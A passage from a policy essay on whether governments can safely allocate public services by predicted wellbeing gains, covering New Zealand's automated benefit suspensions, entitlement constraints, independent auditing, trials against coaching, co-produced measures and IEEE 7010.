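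More human involvement would not necessarily have saved the heating payments. News Wire's *Winter energy payment error was raised inside MSD in April* (2026), an article written by AI that quotes the ministry's full review, reports that a staff member questioned the suspensions on 30 April. Senior managers did not learn the full extent of the problem until 13 August. In between, staff and clients who complained were told that the system was working as the law required, which the review calls "technically correct". A pensioner who appealed would probably have lost for the same reason. Procedural entitlements help people when officials break the rules, but these pensioners needed someone to change the rule.

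Ministers, too, were slow to learn of the backlog. News Wire's *Ministers told Parliament no benefits were cut* (2026), also written by AI, reports that the prime minister told parliament in August that automation and the reviews had not led to main benefits being wrongly cancelled. About a week later, the ministry confirmed that it had wrongly suspended some payments.

The entitlement did make the harm repairable. Because the law fixes what each person should receive, the ministry could go through 51,000 files, calculate what it owed and pay it. If it had allocated help by predicted gain, there would have been no sum to restore. The repair was limited because the ministry has no power under the Social Security Act to compensate people for a wrongful suspension. A woman who borrowed at high interest to cover her rent got the rent back but not the interest.

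### What the government, the union and the Maxim Institute want

Louise Upston, the minister in charge of the 2026 bill, said it would make the welfare system more efficient and consistent without affecting who is eligible (National Party, *Improving welfare system efficiency*, 2026). 1News reports that she also expected fewer errors and more staff time for clients. Another government MP, Scott Simpson, promised that software would make simple decisions and people would make those that need judgement. The government passed the bill under urgency, which let it skip public submissions. The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the stronger safeguards but remained concerned about the broad power to automate.

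The Public Service Association (PSA), the country's largest trade union, welcomes AI that makes its members more productive but opposes using it to replace them. The PSA's *Stop using AI as an excuse to sack public servants* (2026) calls the government's plan to cut 8,700 jobs a gamble. According to Waatea News' *Welfare Warning*, the union blamed the wrongful suspensions on a combination of job cuts, rushed law and automation, and warned of more mistakes. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but the backlog supports its argument that automated reviews still need people to process the replies. In its findings, the ministry blames poor forecasts of the work and does not mention job cuts.

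The Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, published a report on AI in government a few days after the bill passed. In the passages the PSA quotes, the institute supports using AI to raise productivity and improve oversight, but wants it to assist human judgement, not replace it, in decisions that affect people's rights. This principle differs from Simpson's promise, though the two sound similar, in cases such as stopping a benefit because no form has arrived. That decision is simple, so the government can hand it to software, but it also determines whether someone can pay the rent, so on Maxim's principle a person should make it.

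CCS Disability Action's *A machine should never decide if a disabled person survives* (2026) goes further, arguing that a system designed to pay out less must affect who gets paid. This does not necessarily follow, because annual checks can save money by finding people who no longer qualify, and they also raise some payments. But the ministry expects its automation package to save $158 million over five years, and its forecast includes more suspensions and cancellations. Some of the people who lose money will be eligible but will have failed to reply. The organisation also objects that the ministry can rewrite its own automation standard. The ministry must first consult the Privacy Commissioner and the Human Rights Commissioner, and the law now lists what the standard must take into account, but the ministry does not need parliament's approval.

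Officials can also assure the public that they will use automation less widely than the law would allow. RNZ (2025) reported in April that the Salvation Army and the Law Society had objected to a clause that would let automated systems impose sanctions on job seekers. The ministry replied that it did not plan to use automation in that way. The ministry could change that plan without a vote in parliament, so claimants cannot rely on it as they can on a legal rule.

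### When people have a right and get nothing

Entitlements work best for people who know about them and can fill in forms. The British government estimates that roughly a third of pensioner households entitled to Pension Credit, a top-up for those on low incomes, do not claim it. Some have never heard of it, some are ashamed to ask, and some assume they don't qualify. A traditional office treats people who never apply as if they had no claim, but a predictive service could look for them and offer help before they applied.

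Enforcing a right can be exhausting. *I just wanted to give up* (Pradhan, Liss and Wells, 2026) describes Marie Noon, a disabled woman in Michigan who qualified for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. She was refused in 2025 because of an error in the state's computer system, and it took her months to get the refusal reversed. Noon is a former bank manager and good with technology, yet she wanted to give up several times. A person with less education or a worse illness might well have given up.

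Winning an appeal can take so long that the help arrives after the crisis. *An Australian's Struggle for Support in a System Primed to Punish* (O'Donovan, 2026) describes a man who applied for unemployment benefit in June 2025. The authorities granted it on 21 July and cancelled it two days later because he had not agreed a job plan in time. A tribunal decided his case on 16 July 2026, almost a year after the cancellation. Even after a successful appeal, software may fail to apply what the tribunal recommended. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), by the British law reform charity JUSTICE, reports that tribunals often recommended not reassessing a disabled claimant for several years, but automated notices called people for reassessment sooner because the system did not take the recommendation into account.

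An office can also apply its rules correctly while people fare badly, because every rule excludes some people who narrowly fail to qualify, and a clerk who follows it has no reason to ask how they are. Britain's Warm Home Discount takes £150 off the winter energy bills of some poor households. In 2022 the government began requiring most recipients to have high energy costs. White (2023) reported that tens of thousands of financially vulnerable people were probably missing out. People who receive the main part of Pension Credit get the discount automatically, so a pensioner who has never claimed Pension Credit can miss out on both.

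Entitlement rules depend on data as much as models do. LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees* summarises research by Antonio Cordella and Francesco Gualdi on Peru's national system for deciding which households count as poor. They argue that turning poverty into data affects whom the government regards as deserving, so the public must be able to challenge the categories as well as individual decisions. A household wrongly classed as not poor has no right to support until somebody changes the classification.

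For five years, a severely disabled woman in Britain, known as Ms U, received only about half of the minimum that the law guaranteed her. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *An investigation into DWP's handling of migration to Employment and Support Allowance* records her representative's account that she could not afford to heat her home or buy suitable food, and that her mental health was poor. Her legal entitlement did not ensure that she was paid correctly. If the Department for Work and Pensions had asked her once a year how her life was going, her answer might have prompted somebody to look at her file, but they would still have needed the law to work out how much she was owed.

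## Which safeguards could make wellbeing targets workable?

A government that wants a wellbeing target despite these problems can add safeguards. Each of the main proposals addresses only some of the failures, so a workable scheme would need several at once, though some interfere with each other.

### Entitlements as constraints

One way to protect legal entitlements is to take them out of the calculation. The software must give a place to everyone the law entitles to one, and may choose only among the remaining applicants by predicted gain. Its task is then to

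maximise the sum of predicted gains over everyone the service helps,

on condition that the service helps everyone entitled and stays within its number of places.

Suppose a service has 500 places. The law entitles 150 applicants to a place, and each of them would gain 0.3 points of life satisfaction. At least 500 other applicants would gain 0.5 points each.

| Rule | Entitled people helped | Others helped | Total gain |
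|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total only | 0 | 500 | 250 |
| Entitled people first | 150 | 350 | 45 + 175 = 220 |

Without the constraint, the software turns away every person with a legal claim. Adding the constraint reduces the total wellbeing gain by 30 points, or 12%. If the gains last a year, this reduction equals 30 WELLBYs, worth £390,000 under the UK Treasury's guidance.

The real loss from the constraint is probably smaller, because selecting people with the highest predicted gains favours overestimates, whereas the entitled people qualify whatever their predicted gains. If the people selected by prediction actually gain 0.4 points each, the total gain is 200 points without the constraint and 185 with it, a loss of 7.5%.

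A constraint protects entitled people's places however much the others stand to gain. A designer could instead add a bonus to each entitled person's predicted gain, much as a service can give extra weight to the worst off, but this would protect them only while the bonus exceeded the gap between their gain and the others'. Here any bonus above 0.2 would be enough. If a better therapy raised the others' gain to 0.6, a bonus of 0.25 would be too small, and 150 people would lose their places although the law had not changed.

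Somebody has to decide whether a 12% loss is acceptable. *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification* (Jenkins and Nericcio, 2023) describes theories on which no amount of good can justify violating a right, and for people who hold them the size of the loss is irrelevant. But most legislatures consider cost when they create or repeal a benefit, and would want to know the figure. Analysts can calculate it, but that gives them no special authority to say whether it is too high. The office that runs the service is an even worse judge, because its score rises whenever the entitlement shrinks. *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy* (Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues, 2022) argues that a democracy must settle the value judgements behind wellbeing policy in public. On that view, the office should publish the figure and parliament should decide whether to accept the loss. Parliament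 might also prefer to pay for 60 more places, which would bring the total back to 250 without taking anything from the people with a claim.

However, the constraint gives the office a reason to discourage eligible people from applying, because each entitled person who takes a place lowers the total by 0.2 points. A longer form would deter them without breaking any rule. Someone outside the office therefore has to estimate how many eligible people have not applied. The law also has to specify what a place includes, or entitled clients may get the shortest appointments. The other 350 places remain as vulnerable to bad predictions and coached answers as before.

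### Measurement by someone else

Officials who collect the figures that decide their own rewards can improve the figures without improving the service, as some English hospitals did under their waiting-time targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that in 2004/05 the official figures showed emergency departments seeing 96% of patients within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a separate survey said they were seen that quickly. Some patients will have misjudged the time, but the survey gave ministers a figure that hospitals could not adjust. It also showed that the share of patients reporting a wait of under four hours had risen by eight percentage points in two years, so some of the improvement was probably real.

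Bevan and Hood describe an "audit hole" in which much of the data came from the organisations being rated and nobody checked it systematically. When auditors made spot checks at 41 hospital trusts in 2002, they found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Another inquiry found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Bevan and Hood add that a suspicious observer might think the lack of audit suited ministers, since evidence of gaming would have undermined the successes they reported. A body that measures wellbeing therefore needs to be independent of both the ministry and the local office.

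The best experimental evidence on independent checks comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement over two years in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The study covered 473 plants, 233 of them in the new system, according to 3ie, which supported it. For those 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the readings, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

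Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors in the new system reported much more truthfully, and the plants they visited then cut their pollution. In January 2015 the state's regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking for all such audits. The trial changed several things at once, so it cannot show which mattered most.

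The comparison with wellbeing is imperfect. An inspector can measure the same chimney twice, but a client may honestly give a different answer a week later, so a second interview can test only the average answer. Officials can also reach clients before the independent interviewer does, as they can in Beijing. The measuring body could make this harder by choosing clients at random and withholding their names from the office until the interviews are over.

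#### Indicators outside the target

Independent measurement does not help when the score is accurate but the service has neglected something the score does not measure. One major English hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Even accurate waiting times for new patients would not have shown this harm, which appeared in clinical incident forms that were not part of the target.

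A wellbeing service should keep some indicators out of its target and compare them with the score. Suppose that, before an office adopted its target, clients whose life satisfaction rose by 1 point missed an average of 0.5 fewer rent payments a year. If the office later reports an average rise of 0.4 points, missed payments should fall by about 0.2 per client a year. A fall of only 0.05 would be a reason to investigate, but it would not prove that the service had coached clients to report higher scores, because therapy may improve life satisfaction without helping people pay rent.

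These indicators can also become less reliable. If managers lose their jobs when rent arrears fail to match the satisfaction score, arrears become a second target. To limit this, the measuring body could change its indicators every year without announcing them in advance. Such secrecy would be acceptable in a check on the office but unfair in a rule that decides a person's benefit.

#### Audits by group

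An average can improve while some groups lose out, so auditors should also report results separately for groups such as disabled people and ethnic minorities. *Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on AI audits, gives reasons for leaving this to outsiders: internal audits involve conflicts of interest and can omit the concerns of affected communities. It gives the example of predictive policing software, whose makers naturally focus more on the police who buy it than on the residents whose safety it affects.

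*AI auditing* (2024) points out that outside auditors often get access only after a system is in use, and that organisations can easily ignore them. A government could reduce both problems by giving auditors access before launch and requiring organisations to publish a reply. Auditors would still need evidence besides the scores, as the researchers who examined Optum's tool did.

### Randomised trials

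A trial guards against crediting a service with improvements that come from natural recovery or from choosing promising clients. Fabian and colleagues cite "scared straight", an American programme meant to frighten young offenders out of crime. Many people believed it worked until a randomised trial showed that it increased offending. Youth Service NEET is another reason to insist on a comparison group.

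Coaching can bias a trial that measures only the target. If caseworkers press their clients for good answers and nobody presses the control group, the difference will look like a benefit. Researchers can detect some of this coaching by also randomising who asks the question. For example, a caseworker could question half of each group and an independent interviewer could question the other half.

| Average life satisfaction | Caseworker asks | Independent interviewer asks |
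|---|---|---|
| Clients with help | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Clients still waiting | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| Apparent effect of help | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Half the apparent effect disappears when an outsider asks the questions. The rest could still partly reflect coaching, because a client who has rehearsed an answer may repeat it to anyone. The researchers should also compare outcomes that other bodies record and the service cannot directly influence, such as earnings on tax returns or emergency hospital admissions. They should choose these outcomes before the trial starts, based on what the help is supposed to change. For example, a befriending scheme for lonely pensioners might reduce calls to the doctor, but researchers should not expect it to raise earnings.

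Trials conflict with entitlements because a service cannot randomly decide who gets help that the law guarantees. In the earlier example, it could randomise only the 350 places left after entitled people have theirs. The service would then learn little about what the help does for entitled people, although it could still test two forms of help against each other.

If a trial follows people for a year and the office retrains its model every month, the results will apply to a model the office stopped using months earlier. The office could freeze the model during the trial, or keep allocating a small share of places by lot so that it always has a comparison for the current model.

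Results from one setting may not hold in another either. Fabian and colleagues note that the effect of an extra visit to a doctor depends on the number of hospital beds and the doctors' training. People also react to the purpose of a policy. One study used differences in the weather at call centres to show that happier staff are more productive, but staff might resent a wellbeing scheme if they suspected it was meant to get more work out of them.

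### Letting the people affected define wellbeing

None of these checks tests the definition of wellbeing. If the score leaves out what matters to the people concerned, independent interviewers and a well-run trial will only establish that the service raises a flawed score.

Fabian and colleagues think most wellbeing policy goes wrong because experts choose the measure and then calculate how to maximise it. They call this the social planner's perspective, and count Frijters and colleagues among its clearest advocates. They instead recommend a "citizen's perspective", in which the public helps to produce and test knowledge about wellbeing, local measures can differ from national ones, and governments put more effort into a fair process for choosing measures than into finding one universal scale.

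Consultation alone does not meet this standard. When Britain's statistics office asked the public in 2010–11 what mattered to them, people could tick boxes or answer in their own words. One researcher found that the office relied on the tick-box answers, whose options experts had chosen beforehand, and almost entirely overlooked the written ones. Fabian and colleagues prefer co-production, in which people with direct experience, staff who deliver the service and academics design the measure together.

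They tried this with Turn2us, a British charity that helps people in financial hardship. A wide survey identified the main issues, a working group discussed them in depth, a workshop gathered comments from others, and another survey tested the result on more people. Staff warned that long questionnaires deter people in crisis from asking for help. Some participants doubted that life satisfaction was a suitable measure. One woman explained that she had once considered domestic abuse normal, and so nothing to be dissatisfied about, which an expert could not have known from her score. Her comment suggests that co-production can reveal adaptation that a survey misses, at least when people have come to see their past differently.

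The Turn2us project is good evidence that clients can improve a measure. A trial could answer the separate question of whether a service that adopts such a measure does more for its clients.

Developing wellbeing measures with local residents is slow and expensive, and the results are hard to compare. Indigenous Australians who worked on one such measure wanted it to include the quality of recent fishing at local water holes, but that information would be useless for dividing money between their community and a Sydney suburb. Well-organised residents can also dominate local decisions, for instance to block new housing, and officials can use a participatory exercise to make a decision they have already taken look legitimate. Fabian and colleagues therefore reserve the method mainly for decisions important enough to justify the cost and local enough to make it practical. They hope national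 measures can grow out of many local ones.

Co-production also does little to prevent gaming, because an official whose bonus depends on the new measure has the same motive to coach respondents as she had under the old one.

#### Several measures or one?

The people consulted will probably want several measures. Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining a set of metrics with people's own accounts, and van der Maden and colleagues advise against reducing wellbeing to a single metric. Jenkins and Nericcio propose a scorecard of human impacts, based on the work of Sen and Nussbaum, that could include both numbers and descriptions. In one of their examples, a hospital official chooses between a program for detecting eye disease that raises more false alarms and one that misses more cases.

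A scorecard suits decisions made by a person, who can weigh the entries and explain the choice. Software that ranks thousands of applicants still needs a rule for combining the entries. Designers can't avoid this problem by including every measure, because they must still justify the ones they act on, as *Measuring the right thing* (2025) argues about fairness metrics.

### IEEE 7010

In 2020 the IEEE, an international association of engineers that writes technical standards, published IEEE 7010, a procedure for assessing how an AI system affects wellbeing. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who helped to write the procedure, explain in their paper *IEEE 7010* that it is a recommended practice. It sets out what organisations should do if they adopt it, whereas a full standard sets out what they must do.

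The procedure has five activities:

1. The designers work out whom the system might affect, including people who never use it, and interview some of them.
2. They choose indicators from twelve domains, among them health, work, community, government and satisfaction with life, and record the reason for each choice.
3. They collect data before the launch and afterwards, both from the people affected and from a similar population.
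4. They analyse the changes and use the results to improve the system.
5. They repeat the process, revising the indicators as they learn more.

Under this procedure, the imaginary benefits office would have to talk to applicants it had refused as well as those it had helped. It would also have to look beyond life satisfaction, since the government domain includes indicators of human rights. Both steps improve on a single score. But the same organisation builds the system, picks the indicators and collects the data, so the conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's audits remains. Schiff and colleagues accept that it is hard to attribute changes in wellbeing to a particular product, and comparison with a similar population gives weaker evidence than a randomised control group. The procedure also lets the organisation decide what to do if the results are bad.

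In 2020 there were no case studies of the document's use. IEEE (2020) still lists it as active, with no current projects in the working group that wrote it, and no public body is known to apply it. Public bodies have tried other procedures. Vienna tested one on software that sorts customer requests, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics Applied to the City of Vienna*. Apolitical, a network for public servants, describes trials of an ethical assessment designed by UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Bogotá's city government used it on a chatbot for residents, and five public bodies in Peru used it on their own systems. These assessments cover matters such as privacy, transparency and accountability, and a chatbot could do well on all of them without improving anyone's life.

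The OECD reports that the Australian Capital Territory's government requires wellbeing impact assessments for Cabinet submissions and budget proposals. Officials use these assessments to appraise policies, not to check software that is already making decisions.

### Keeping wellbeing out of the target

A government can also use wellbeing data only for monitoring and appraisal, as New Zealand did, instead of optimising for wellbeing. This removes most of the reason to coach survey respondents.

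The obvious drawback is that governments may take no notice. Britain's statistics office had 60 wellbeing measures in 2025, but Davidson (2025), in *Why wellbeing must drive government decisions*, wrote that governments across the country had yet to show that such data influenced policy or spending. Davidson works for Carnegie UK, which campaigns for wellbeing policy and so has high expectations, but New Zealand's experience supports the same conclusion.

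Hospital waiting lists give an idea of what pressure on managers can achieve. In the early 2000s England published ratings of its hospitals, and managers who missed the main targets risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland did not do this. At the end of March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned admission, while the share was 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. Bevan and Hood caution that nobody knows how much of England's improvement was genuine. But misreporting would have had to be enormous to explain the whole difference, so some patients probably had their operations sooner than they would have if the figures had only been shown on a dashboard.

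A target also needs consequences to have much effect. From 1996, English ambulance services were meant to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only about 40%. After the target began to count towards their ratings, the worst reported nearly 70%. Some of that improvement came from altered records, a usual result of such pressure.

Giving up optimisation would also reduce the total gain in the service with 500 places. Suppose the service helps the 150 entitled people and then fills the other 350 places in order of application. If the average applicant gains 0.3 points, instead of the 0.5 gained by people the software would choose, the total is 150 points, compared with 220 when the software fills those places. That loss of 70 points is more than twice the loss from the entitlements. It is real only if the software's predictions are good,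 which the service would need a trial to establish.

Governments can set targets for specific services and measure wellbeing without making it a target. The Nuffield Trust's *Fact or Fiction?* warns that health targets require huge volumes of guidance to prevent gaming, but that a broad instruction to do good is too subjective to replace them. A benefits office could have targets for measures such as how quickly eligible people receive their money and how many of its refusals a tribunal overturns. An independent body would survey claimants' life satisfaction, with no reward attached to the result. If payments became faster while satisfaction fell, ministers would have a reason to find out why, and could trust the survey more because nobody at the office would have gained by changing the answers.
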